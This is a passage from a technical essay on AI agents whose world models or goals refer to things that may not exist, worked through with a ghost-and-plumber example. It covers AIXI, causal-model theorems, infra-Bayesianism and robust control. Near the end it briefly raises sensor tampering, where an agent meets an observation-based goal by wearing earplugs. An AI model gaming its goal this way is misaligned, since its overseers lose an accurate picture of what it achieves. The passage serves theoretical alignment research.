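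*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes growing interest in agents that learn how the world works and use this knowledge to guide their actions, particularly robots that face many different tasks. It also notes that people use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. A planner that searches any such model for the highest predicted reward tends to find plans whose reward the model overestimates, and this can happen even when the utility function is exactly right.

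In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on records of random behavior in it, and gave them goals consisting of many steps. With more training, the agents could handle longer goals with a low average failure rate relative to the best possible agent. But at every amount of training and every goal length, they failed completely on some goals that the best agent had a chance of achieving. This is what one would expect from a learner that is accurate on average but has gaps. It is not direct evidence of the optimizer's curse, which concerns the gap between an agent's success and what it expected, because the experiment compared the agents' success with the best possible success.

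### When some hypotheses lack what the goal is about

Now suppose the agent's model includes houses without a ghost. Let $M_G$ be the hypotheses with a ghost and $M_0$ the ones without. A utility function that searches each hypothesis for a ghost and scores its mood finds nothing to score in $M_0$, so the designer has to supply a default value. A constant $c$ looks harmless. The expected utility of a policy is then

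$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in M_G} w(\nu \mid h_t)\, \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\pi}(U) \;+\; c \sum_{\nu \in M_0} w(\nu \mid h_t)$$

The second term is the same for every policy, because the agent's choice has no effect on which hypothesis is true. It therefore cancels when the agent compares two policies:

$$V(\pi) - V(\pi') = \sum_{\nu \in M_G} w(\nu \mid h_t)\,\big[\mathbb{E}_{\nu,\pi}(U) - \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\pi'}(U)\big]$$

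Dividing this by $W$, the total probability of $M_G$, gives the difference in expected utility given that there is a ghost. Since $W$ is positive, dividing by it doesn't change which policy is better, so the agent ranks policies exactly as it would if it were certain that the ghost existed, even if $W$ is one in a billion.

If the ghost would hate the drilling, the agent refuses the plumber, even though it is almost certain that the noise comes from the pipes. It refuses however little the ghost's mood is worth, because nothing else is at stake. This differs from Pascal's wager, which multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous prize. The agent also wouldn't give up anything to find out whether the ghost exists, because the answer wouldn't change what it does.

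This result holds for any value of $c$, even if different ghostless hypotheses have different constants. It also doesn't depend on what those hypotheses predict. They can be detailed and accurate about pipes, plumbers and heating bills without influencing the agent.

### Adding a second goal

A second goal that every hypothesis can score changes this. Suppose that drilling costs 50 in contentment if there is a ghost, and that new pipes save heating costs worth 1 whether or not there is a ghost. Accepting the plumber's offer is then worth

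$$1 - 50W$$

compared with refusing it. If the ghost has a probability of 50 percent, accepting is worse by 24. At 10 percent it is worse by 4, and the agent becomes indifferent at 2 percent. Below that, the heating costs decide. In general, the second goal takes over when the probability of the ghost falls below the ratio of the two stakes, which here is 1/50.

The agent also has a reason to investigate now. If it assigns a 50 percent probability to there being a ghost, it would give up as much as 0.5 to know for certain, because half the time it would learn that it can accept the offer and gain 1.

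If the evidence is good, the second goal can soon determine the agent's choices. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and each night's observations are twice as likely if there is no ghost. After five nights the probability of the ghost is 3.0 percent and the agent still refuses. After six nights it is 1.5 percent and the agent accepts. If the ghost's mood mattered a million times as much, the agent would need 26 nights, only 20 more, because the probability of the ghost falls exponentially.

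Some ghost hypotheses, however, never become less likely relative to the pipes, such as the one in which the ghost knocks exactly when cooling pipes would. If the agent's prior for this ghost is a tenth of its prior for the pipes alone, $W$ never falls below about 9 percent. The agent will then refuse the plumber forever, however many nights of ordinary plumbing it hears, because its prior determines the decision and the data can't change it.

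### Other default values

The constant value assigned to outcomes without the entity matters if an action can create or remove the entity. Suppose a house has a ghost, the agent values a content ghost at 100 and a discontented one at 0, and the agent can hire an exorcist. If a house without a ghost counts as 100, because it contains no unhappy ghosts, the agent hires the exorcist unless it is certain that the ghost is content. If such a house counts as 0, the agent has no reason to hire one. If it counts as 50, the agent hires one when it thinks the ghost is more likely discontented than content.

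A designer could instead fill the gap with an average, giving each action the same expected value in ghostless houses as in haunted ones. This has the same effect as dropping the ghostless hypotheses and rescaling the rest. It removes the influence of evidence against the ghost even when the agent has a second goal. Accepting the plumber's offer would lower expected contentment by 50 whatever the probability of the ghost, so the agent would accept only if new pipes saved more than 50.

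What happens in a house without a ghost affects the agent's choice only if the default varies with it. Suppose that in such a house the utility function scores quiet nights instead, and that new pipes would bring quiet nights worth 30. Accepting the offer is now worth $1 + 30(1-W) - 50W$, so the agent accepts when the ghost's probability is below about 39 percent instead of 2 percent. But someone has to decide that quiet nights are the right substitute for a content ghost, and how much they are worth.

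### Probability that the model leaves unassigned

The hypotheses so far always said what would happen next, even if they said nothing about the ghost. AIXI also has to include hypotheses that stop making predictions. Its hypotheses are programs, some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. For such a hypothesis, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The missing probability after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is

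$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_o \nu(o \mid h, a)$$

Mathematicians call a function that may lose probability in this way a semimeasure. For example, once the plumber has opened the wall, a hypothesis might assign probability 0.3 to knocking and 0.3 to silence, leaving 0.4 unassigned.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The agent needs a new observation before it can choose its next action, so if none arrives, it never acts again. They prove that for an agent that maximizes expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. Nobody has to write this zero into the agent, because steps that never take place contribute nothing to the formula for expected reward.

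Death has an implicit reward of zero, so shifting the other rewards can reverse the agent's behavior. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are zero or more and it has an alternative worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes any action that leads to certain death. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally wouldn't change the agent's choices, but here the reward for death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

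An agent that has to learn about its environment also gets biased evidence about death, because it never observes its own. If one hypothesis gives a 10 percent chance of death at every step and another gives no chance but otherwise makes the same predictions, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. Starting from even odds, the safe hypothesis is favored by about 194 to 1 after 50 steps. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk on the path it follows goes to zero, whatever the true risk, even though the true environment is among its hypotheses. AIXI may still predict that actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

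Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A hypothesis may make no prediction about an open wall without implying that the agent could die there. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The hypothesis then stands for a credal set containing every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does. These distributions can assign the missing probability to any continuation of the history.

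They evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, which is a worst-case rule. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, this equals a quantity called the Choquet integral:

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge x)\, dx$$

For each level $x$, the integral takes the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to a utility of at least $x$, and it adds these up over all levels. Missing probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation would reach that level.

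If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is a reward of zero forever. Ignorance then gives the same values as death, which is why the difference is easy to miss in AIXI's usual setting. It becomes visible when zero is not a possible reward. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action pays 1 and is safe, while the other pays 2 but leaves half the probability unassigned each time. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, so always taking the safe action is worth exactly 1. The value of always taking the risky action depends on how one treats the missing probability:

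| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of the risky action | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible continuation | 4/3 | Risky |
| Rescaling, so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1 | 2 | Risky |

In the second row, the worst case after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 at every later step, the same as the safe action gives. In the third, the agent ignores the gap and expects a reward of 2 every time. All three rows use the same hypothesis and rewards, and no observation made before the predictions stop can show which row is right.

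A constant default didn't affect the plumber decision when the ghost was the only goal, because accepting the offer didn't change the probability of a ghostless house. Here the default matters because the agent's action determines how much probability is left unassigned.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophically justified way of rescaling, and they don't claim that ignorance requires pessimism. One technical advantage of the worst-case value is that, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate it from below, which is not always possible for the value under the death reading. But the worst-case value requires a score for every possible continuation. A utility function over histories can score any sequence of knocks, so it meets this requirement. If the goal is about the ghost's mood, a continuation that no hypothesis describes contains no mood to score, so the designer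 has to choose a default again.

### Whether competence requires a correct model

One objection is that an agent with such a bad model couldn't be very competent, because an agent that copes with many different situations must have learned what causes what, at least for the things its utility depends on. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

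Their agent makes a single decision in an environment whose variables influence one another. An intervention changes one of these variables from outside while leaving the other causal relations alone. The theorem uses local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing it, flipping it or shifting it, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent's regret is how much expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment. If the regret is at most $\delta$ under every such intervention, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model $\hat P$ of everything that its utility depends on, directly or indirectly, with errors of at most

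$$\big|\hat P(x \mid \text{causes of } x) - P(x \mid \text{causes of } x)\big| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

The bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when the regret is zero and grows linearly while the regret is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is provably enough to find policies with low regret.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the method with a choice between two treatments, where a hidden variable decides which one works. With invented numbers, suppose treatment A cures 90 percent of patients who have a hidden trait and 20 percent of the others, while treatment B cures 60 percent of both groups. An experimenter varies the share $\alpha$ of patients with the trait and tells the agent what it is. The best policy switches from B to A where

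$$0.9\alpha + 0.2(1-\alpha) = 0.6$$

which is at $\alpha = 0.57$. An agent that thought A cured 40 percent of patients without the trait would switch at 0.4. Just above that point, it would cure 48 percent of its patients with A when it could have cured 60 percent with B. An agent with low regret can't make such a large mistake, so its switching point reveals roughly how well the treatments work. The proof repeats this trick with different mixtures of interventions until it has recovered every causal relation that matters.

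The theorem has several assumptions:

- Whoever recovers the model already knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent has low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. The agent may know which intervention is in force, although one that does equally well without knowing also qualifies.
- The agent's decision affects its utility directly and does not change the environment variables that the utility depends on. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would survive without this assumption, which mainly simplifies the proof.
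- The best policy depends on the state of the environment, and there are no exact coincidences that hide a variable's influence. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the utility and not its average would leave no trace in the agent's choices.

The theorem covers goals about things the agent can't observe, such as the hidden trait in the medical example, which the agent and its instruments may never detect. But regret has to be measured in the real utility, so the goal must refer to a variable that exists. Regret is undefined for an agent that wants to please a ghost, because no variable in the environment corresponds to the ghost's mood.

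Happiness exists, so the theorem applies to an agent that judges it from a camera. Suppose this agent decides who needs a counselor, and the camera responds mainly to the light in the room. If someone intervenes to keep the light on, most people appear to be smiling, and the agent overlooks most of the unhappy ones. Its regret is high, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The theorem shows only that such an agent isn't competent in the required sense, not that it can't exist. Testing an agent for this competence requires knowing how happy people really are under each intervention, which the agent's records don't contain.

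Training an agent on observable success gives a weaker result. Suppose the agent instead bets on whether the next picture will show a smile, and does well even when someone changes the light or people's moods. The pictures depend on both, so by the theorem the agent must know roughly how each affects them. The earlier agent with one hidden cause would fail. If someone made everyone happy without changing the light, it would expect a smile 85 percent of the time, but smiles would appear only 55 percent of the time. It would pay 0.8 for a bet that pays 1 on a smile and lose 0.25 on average. An agent that succeeds has the right information about happiness, but its goal is still to win bets on smiles.

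Richens and Everitt also point out that if the training data can't identify the causal model, the agent can't learn it, even with an incentive to do so, and therefore can't generalize. The theorem therefore counts against the reply. Camera readings alone can't show which of two hidden causes is happiness, so no method of learning from them can guarantee low regret when happiness itself is the goal.

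Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a companion theorem for agents that act over many steps in an environment they can fully observe. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made up of at most $n$ successive stages, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability $p$ of each transition between states with an error of at most

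$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the goals get longer, even if the agent usually fails. No such result is possible for agents that care only about the next step, because a policy can be optimal for every next-step goal without containing any information about the probabilities.

The bound is loose for rare events. If an agent is optimal for goals of up to 101 stages, the bound for a transition with probability 0.001 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents may not need to learn some rare transitions. A planner that searches for unusual routes might rely on those transitions.

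Earlier results leave open what such an agent must learn about latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that observe their environment only partly or not at all, and to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. It holds even for an agent that receives the same observation in every state, because the goals in the proof require very little planning. The agent makes one informed choice, about which of two outcomes is more likely, and can then move at random until it has visited the relevant state often enough. It can achieve its goal without knowing that it has done so. This works only because there is no penalty for taking a long time.

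The extension requires goals to be stated in terms of real states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, when all states look the same, any goal about observations is trivial. So the theorem gives no general guarantee about hidden states for an agent with goals about observations, and Cifuentes leaves open how much one could still recover about those states from the agent's behavior.

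These methods can also recover a false model. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent does well only by the standards of its own model, their procedure returns that model. For the agent that always burns incense, the procedure would return the belief that hymns work on 40 percent of nights, when they actually work on 90 percent. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't recover even this false model, because, as Levine notes, the same behavior fits many combinations of a goal and a model. An agent that refuses the plumber may believe in a ghost and want it to be content, or it may have an accurate model of the pipes and like the sound of knocking.

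## Decision rules that allow for a wrong model

An agent that maximizes expected utility treats its hypotheses as the only possibilities, so it never hedges against all of them being false. In the bet on the glued coins, this cost it a sure 0.3 on every toss. Several groups of researchers keep the utility function but change how the agent chooses. Their rules can protect an agent that bets on coins, but it is less clear that they can help an agent that wants a ghost to be content, because that agent's model is also wrong about what exists.

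### Sets of distributions as hypotheses

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a credal set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. The set must be closed and convex, which means it includes its limits and every weighted average of its members. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution that assigns probability 1 to those zeros, whatever probabilities it assigns to the odd-numbered bits.

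The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks why a Bayesian couldn't average over the set. Kosoy replies that the average is another single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits too. The agent has to be able to compute those predictions, but the process that produces the odd bits may be far too complex for the agent to compute. With a credal set, the agent can learn the pattern in the even bits and make no prediction about the odd ones.

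Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, apply this to repeated decisions. In each round the agent takes an action $a$, receives an observation $o$, and calculates a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ gives a credal set $M(a)$ for each action, and the action's value is its expected reward in the worst case:

$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r(a,o)]$$

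The environment is consistent with $M$ if it always draws the observation from some distribution in $M(a)$. It may use a different distribution each time and may choose it in response to the agent's past behavior. The agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\Big]$$

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ in every consistent environment, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least the best worst-case value. If the truth is consistent with several hypotheses, the agent gets at least the highest of their values. Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$ in two classes of problems, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average shortfall. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) has a bound of the same order. These results are about how much data an agent needs, and Appel and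 Kosoy don't have an efficient algorithm that achieves their bound.

### The coin bet again

The agent with the glued coins was right that the average number of heads is 1, but wrong that the coins land independently. If it keeps only the correct belief, its credal set contains every distribution on 0, 1 and 2 heads with a mean of 1. Each of these distributions gives 0 and 2 heads the same probability $p$, so exactly one head has probability $1-2p$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The bet on exactly one head is therefore worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent takes the sure 0.3.

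If the coins are independent and fair, the bet is worth 0.5, so the agent gives up 0.2 per toss by being cautious. The agent never discovers its mistake, because the set also includes independent coins and its rule ignores how often one head comes up.

A Bayesian could also fix the original model by considering every distribution with a mean of 1 and learning which is right. With a uniform prior over the probability of one head, it would turn down the bet after two tosses without a mixed result, and it would learn to take the bet if the coins were independent. This approach assumes that the probability of one head stays the same, and when it does, the approach looks better than the credal set. Suppose instead that an opponent glues the coins whenever the agent is about to bet, and otherwise makes them land on opposite sides. The number of heads still has a mean of 1 on every toss. The Bayesian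 bets whenever its estimate of the probability of one head is above 0.3, which lowers the estimate, and declines otherwise, which raises it. In the long run, it declines on 30 percent of tosses and loses every bet on the rest, for an average of 0.09.

| Long-run average per toss | Coins always glued | Coins independent | Opponent controls the glue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian that assumes independence | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
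| Bayesian with every fixed distribution of mean 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Worst case over all distributions of mean 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Low-regret learner with that set and independent fair coins as separate hypotheses | at least 0.3 | at least 0.5 | at least 0.3 |

The learner in the last row could bet until its losses were too large to be plausible with independent coins, then take the sure payment. Much of the payoff lost to caution therefore results from using only one large set.

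The guarantee still requires the truth to lie in one of the sets. If the glued coins landed heads only 40 percent of the time, the mean would be 0.8. An agent certain that the mean is 1 would then turn down a sure 0.9 to be paid the number of heads, and would receive 0.1 less on average. Someone has to decide which parts of the model to trust. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, similarly note that worst-case rules in general require someone to specify the set of distributions, and that the rule alone doesn't determine how the set should change with new information.

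### Keeping to a plan

Updating a credal set is harder than updating a prior. Suppose that on a given night there is a knock with probability 1/3, and otherwise a creak or silence with unknown probabilities. The agent sleeps through the night and scores 1 if it was silent. If there was a noise, the agent must guess whether it was a knock or a creak, and scores 1 if the guess is right.

Before the night, the best plan is to guess a creak, because creaks and silence together have probability 2/3 in every distribution in the set. Guessing a knock guarantees only 1/3, since silence may have probability zero. In the morning the agent learns that there was a noise. If it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the probability of a knock is between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of a creak is between 0 and 2/3. Guessing a knock now has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan, even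 though it had already planned for a noise.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by giving each distribution $\mu$ a scale factor $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. Let $L$ be 1 where the observed event happens and 0 elsewhere. Before a final rescaling, the update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(1-L)\,u]\big)$$

The offset is the expected utility from what might have happened but didn't, which in the example is the probability of silence. With the offset, a creak is still worth 2/3 in every distribution and a knock only 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan.

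### A test with a trap

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that works this way. In one experiment, it chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. The world could be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether the world was risky, but had an ordinary prior about which arm gave the reward more often.

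When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian with the correct prior. A Bayesian that gave risky worlds a prior of 1 percent had a median regret of 609.6. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, while a Bayesian with the correct prior had 0.4. The arms differ by 0.4 in a safe world, so 39.6 is the regret from choosing the worse arm 99 times.

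Aryal and colleagues call the bad prior severely misspecified, but it gave the true kind of world a positive probability, so realizability held. The experiment shows that a worst-case rule can protect against a bad prior when the designer already knows about the trap. It doesn't test what happens when the trap is missing from every hypothesis.

### Credal sets and the ghost

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the agent must be able to calculate its reward from its actions and observations, so the reward can't depend on the ghost's mood. If we extend the credal sets to cover the mood as well as the knocking, but place no limits on the mood, the ghost is discontented in the worst case of every policy. The ghost then doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the agent accepts the plumber's offer because of the heating costs. This seems like a good result, but the same rule would make an agent ignore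 the happiness of a real person whom it couldn't observe.

If the sets do limit how the agent's actions affect the mood, the agent's choice depends on the default value for a house without a ghost, which canceled out under expected utility when it was constant. Say the ghost's contentment is 80 if the agent refuses the plumber and 30 if it accepts, new pipes save heating costs worth 1, and a ghostless house counts as $c$. If a single credal set contains both houses, refusing is worth the smaller of 80 and $c$, and accepting is worth the smaller of 31 and $c+1$. The agent accepts if $c$ is below 31 and refuses if it is above. Evidence about whether the ghost exists doesn't change this choice as long as both houses remain in the set.

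Kosoy says in the AXRP interview that human values may not be expressible in terms of what a person receives and does. Her later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, therefore also changes what the utility function is about.

### Robust control

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a single trusted model and consider distributions near it. In Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, the decision maker fears that the data come from a perturbed version of this model, with KL divergence limiting the size of the perturbation. One can picture an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent but pays for each change. The agent values an action under a hypothesis $q$ at

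$$V_\lambda(a, q) = \min_{p}\Big(\mathbb{E}_p[u] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-\lambda u}\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ measures the agent's distrust of its model. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty for changes becomes too large for the opponent to make them, and the value approaches ordinary expected utility. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the value approaches that of the worst outcome the model allows.

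For the bet under the closest hypothesis, which gives exactly one head a probability of 0.5, the value is

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\big(0.5 + 0.5\,e^{-\lambda}\big)$$

This falls below 0.3 when $\lambda$ is above about 1.8. At that level of distrust, the opponent lowers the probability of one head from 50 to 14 percent. If the coins are in fact independent, the agent again gives up 0.2 per toss.

Unlike a credal set, this rule offers a guarantee that weakens gradually. The true distribution $\mu$ is among those that the opponent could choose, so the action's real expected utility is at least

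$$V_\lambda(a, q) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,q)$$

The guarantee is strong if the model is nearly right and may be useless if it is badly wrong. Another version of robust control lets the opponent choose any distribution whose divergence from the model is within a fixed limit, which makes it a worst-case rule over a credal set. The agent turns down the bet if the limit is above 0.082 nats, and the bet's value drops to zero at 0.693 nats, where the set first includes the glued coins.

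Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions Under Model Misspecification*, give axioms for a decision maker who has several models and regards all of them as simplifications. With a KL penalty, their cautious criterion takes the worst case twice, first over alternatives to each model and then over the models in the set $Q$:

$$\min_{q \in Q}\; V_\lambda(a, q)$$

Doubt about which model is best is different from doubt about whether any model is right. If $Q$ contains every pair of independent coins with the same bias, it includes coins that never land heads. The bet and a payment equal to the number of heads are then both worth 0, even if the agent is sure that one of its models is true. In the 2020 version of their work, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also cover a Bayesian form in which the agent can average $V_\lambda(a,q)$ over its posterior, so evidence can reduce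 its doubt about which model is best.

Some robust-control problems include quantities that the agent never sees. *Robust estimation and control under commitment* studies a decision maker who receives signals about hidden variables and considers a set of models that are hard to distinguish statistically from the trusted one. Considering these alternatives can help if a hidden variable is real but the trusted model is wrong about how it behaves.

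The rule can't make the agent consider that there is no ghost if the trusted model rules this out. Every alternative model without a ghost then has an infinite penalty, so the agent hedges only against the ghost's possible moods. If the trusted model gives a ghostless house a small probability, the opponent shifts probability towards whichever has the lower utility, the house with a ghost or the one without. The default value the designer gives a ghostless house therefore affects how much probability the agent's decision gives to the ghost.

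### Distrust that depends on the fit

Robust control leaves open how large $\lambda$ should be. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes it depend on how well the model has explained the data. His agent updates its beliefs about the hypotheses by Bayes' rule and averages the robust values over its posterior. After $t$ observations, it sets its distrust to

$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{c\,t}\,\ln\frac{\text{likelihood of the data under the best unrestricted distribution}}{\text{likelihood of the data under the best hypothesis in the model}}$$

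The unrestricted distributions are a broad class that includes the truth, and they don't need to explain anything because they serve only as a benchmark. The constant $c$ sets how much misfit the agent tolerates. The purely Bayesian agent with the glued coins had no reason to check its model against such a benchmark.

Lanzani's theorems require that every outcome the model allows be possible in reality. So suppose the glue fails once in a thousand tosses and the agent considers only biases between 1 and 99 percent. The average misfit then approaches 0.685 nats per toss, and $\lambda_t$ approaches $0.685/c$. The agent eventually turns down the bet if $c$ is below about 0.38. If the coins are independent instead, the average misfit goes to zero, so the agent comes to trust its model and takes the bet, and its caution lowers its payoff only at the start.

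In one of Lanzani's examples, a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or stay out. A correct bet earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 90 percent or that it is 40 percent. The second is closer to the truth, so an ordinary Bayesian ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. The formula implies that Lanzani's agent stays out in the long run if $c$ is below 0.2. That stops the losses, but the agent never bets on heads, which would earn 0.2 per toss.

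Agents may also react to misfit more weakly or more strongly than this rule requires. Lanzani shows where each kind ends up if its model is wrong and its behavior settles down:

| Agent | Distrust compared with the average misfit | Where it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Becomes negligible | A Berk-Nash equilibrium, as if it had no distrust |
| Statistically sophisticated | Stays proportional | The best robust-control choice under the closest hypotheses |
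| Demanding | Grows without limit | The best worst case over all distributions that the model does not rule out |

A demanding agent takes small early failures as seriously as a statistician would take failures in a very long record. If it were offered a payment equal to the number of heads from the nearly glued coins, it would value the payment at 0 and trade it for a guaranteed 0.01, even though the payment is worth 1 on average.

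Lanzani argues for the proportional rule because it can make an agent both safe and consistent. A safe agent's long-run average payoff is at least about as high as the best payoff it could guarantee under every possible outcome. A consistent agent does about as well as possible if its model is nearly right. For suitable problems, some value of $c$ gives the agent both properties, and in some problems every rule that is systematically more lenient or more demanding lacks at least one of them. But the right $c$ depends on the problem, and the result assumes that a single hypothesis is closest to the truth whatever the agent does.

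The choice between smoke and hymns violates that assumption. An agent that always burns incense finds that $t = 0.6$ fits its records perfectly, so it has no distrust and keeps burning incense. If it sings one evening in ten, the misfit is about 0.05 nats per evening, so its distrust is positive. But it still prefers smoke, because its model gives smoke a 55 percent chance of a quiet night and hymns 45 percent. Distrust lowers the robust value of both options, but smoke's remains higher at every level of $\lambda$ because both offer the same prize and smoke has the higher probability of winning it.

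The rule does improve the choices of the worker who treats a progressive tax as a fixed percentage of income. Lanzani shows that distrust reduces the worker's excess effort, because working less reduces exposure to a tax the worker doesn't understand. He connects this to a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, in which about 40 percent of people had beliefs that fit this simplification but 20 percent fewer acted on it. Distrust would produce such a gap, though people may fail to act on their beliefs for other reasons. Lanzani also finds that distrust can worsen some biases, including neglect of correlations.

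Sometimes the agent never settles on one policy. In Lanzani's account of monetary policy, a central bank's models explain the results of a cautious policy well, so the bank distrusts them less and tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank becomes cautious again.

When a goal is about a latent variable, the agent measures misfit only on what it observes, so it can miss errors in its conclusions about that variable. The agent that judged happiness from three camera readings fitted them perfectly, so its long-run distrust of its model would be zero, even though it was far too sure of its conclusions about happiness. An agent would also completely trust a model of the ghost that forecast the knocking perfectly. If the model forecast the knocking badly, the agent would be more cautious about the ghost's mood but would have no reason to doubt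 that the ghost exists.

### Choosing a model by its returns

In Lanzani's coin example, the hypothesis that fits worse leads to the better bet. Joseph and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, propose choosing hypotheses on that basis. Let $\pi_\nu$ be the policy that would be best if $\nu$ were true, and let $\hat J$ be the return that the data suggest a policy would really earn. The agent chooses

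$$\hat\nu = \arg\max_{\nu \in M}\; \hat J(\pi_\nu)$$

In Lanzani's example, an agent using this rule picks the hypothesis that heads come up 90 percent of the time and earns 0.2 per toss. The agent also turns down the bet on the glued coins.

The rule helps the agent that sings one evening in ten, because that agent's records show hymns working better than smoke. Hymns are the better choice under any hypothesis with $t$ below 0.5, so the agent picks one of those hypotheses and switches to hymns. Neither likelihood nor distrust could make it switch. An agent that has never sung doesn't switch under this rule either, because it has no records to estimate the return on singing from. And if the agent compares many policies on little data, it will tend to overestimate the return on the one it picks, which is known as the optimizer's curse.

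A model chosen for one goal may be useless for another. A model in which two coins each have a 10 percent chance of heads gives the right answer about the original bet. But it predicts an average of 0.2 heads when the real average is 1, so the same agent would choose a sure payment of 0.5 over a payment equal to the number of heads.

Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model is good enough for a given set of policies and value functions. A hypothesis $\nu$ is value-equivalent to the true environment $\mu$ if, for every state $s$, every policy $\pi$ in the first set and every function $v$ in the second,

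$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu,\pi}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s\big]$$

where $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ the next state, and $\gamma$ the weight on future rewards. The hypothesis may be wrong about anything that doesn't affect these averages. If the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer hypotheses qualify.

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero uses a model of this kind. Its designers trained the model to predict rewards, values and promising moves, but not to reconstruct the board or screen, and the program became very strong at Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker et al., 2025) shows that the usual objectives for training such models don't always recover the correct model and values, and proposes corrections.

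All these methods need rewards that the agent can record. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same knocking, but incense makes the ghost content 90 percent of the time under the first and 60 percent under the second. The agent's records don't show whether the ghost was content, so it can't estimate $\hat J$ from them. If it uses each hypothesis's own estimate, it will choose the first simply because that one predicts more contentment. If it counts quiet nights instead, it can compare the returns, but then its goal is no longer about the ghost.

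## Defining the goal by what could be observed

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a ghost content. If this is replaced with the goal of observing quiet nights, the agent no longer pursues the ghost's contentment, but its goal still applies if every hypothesis in its model is false. The weakness of a utility function that depends only on observations is that the agent can also satisfy it by wearing earplugs.

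### Control of the sensors

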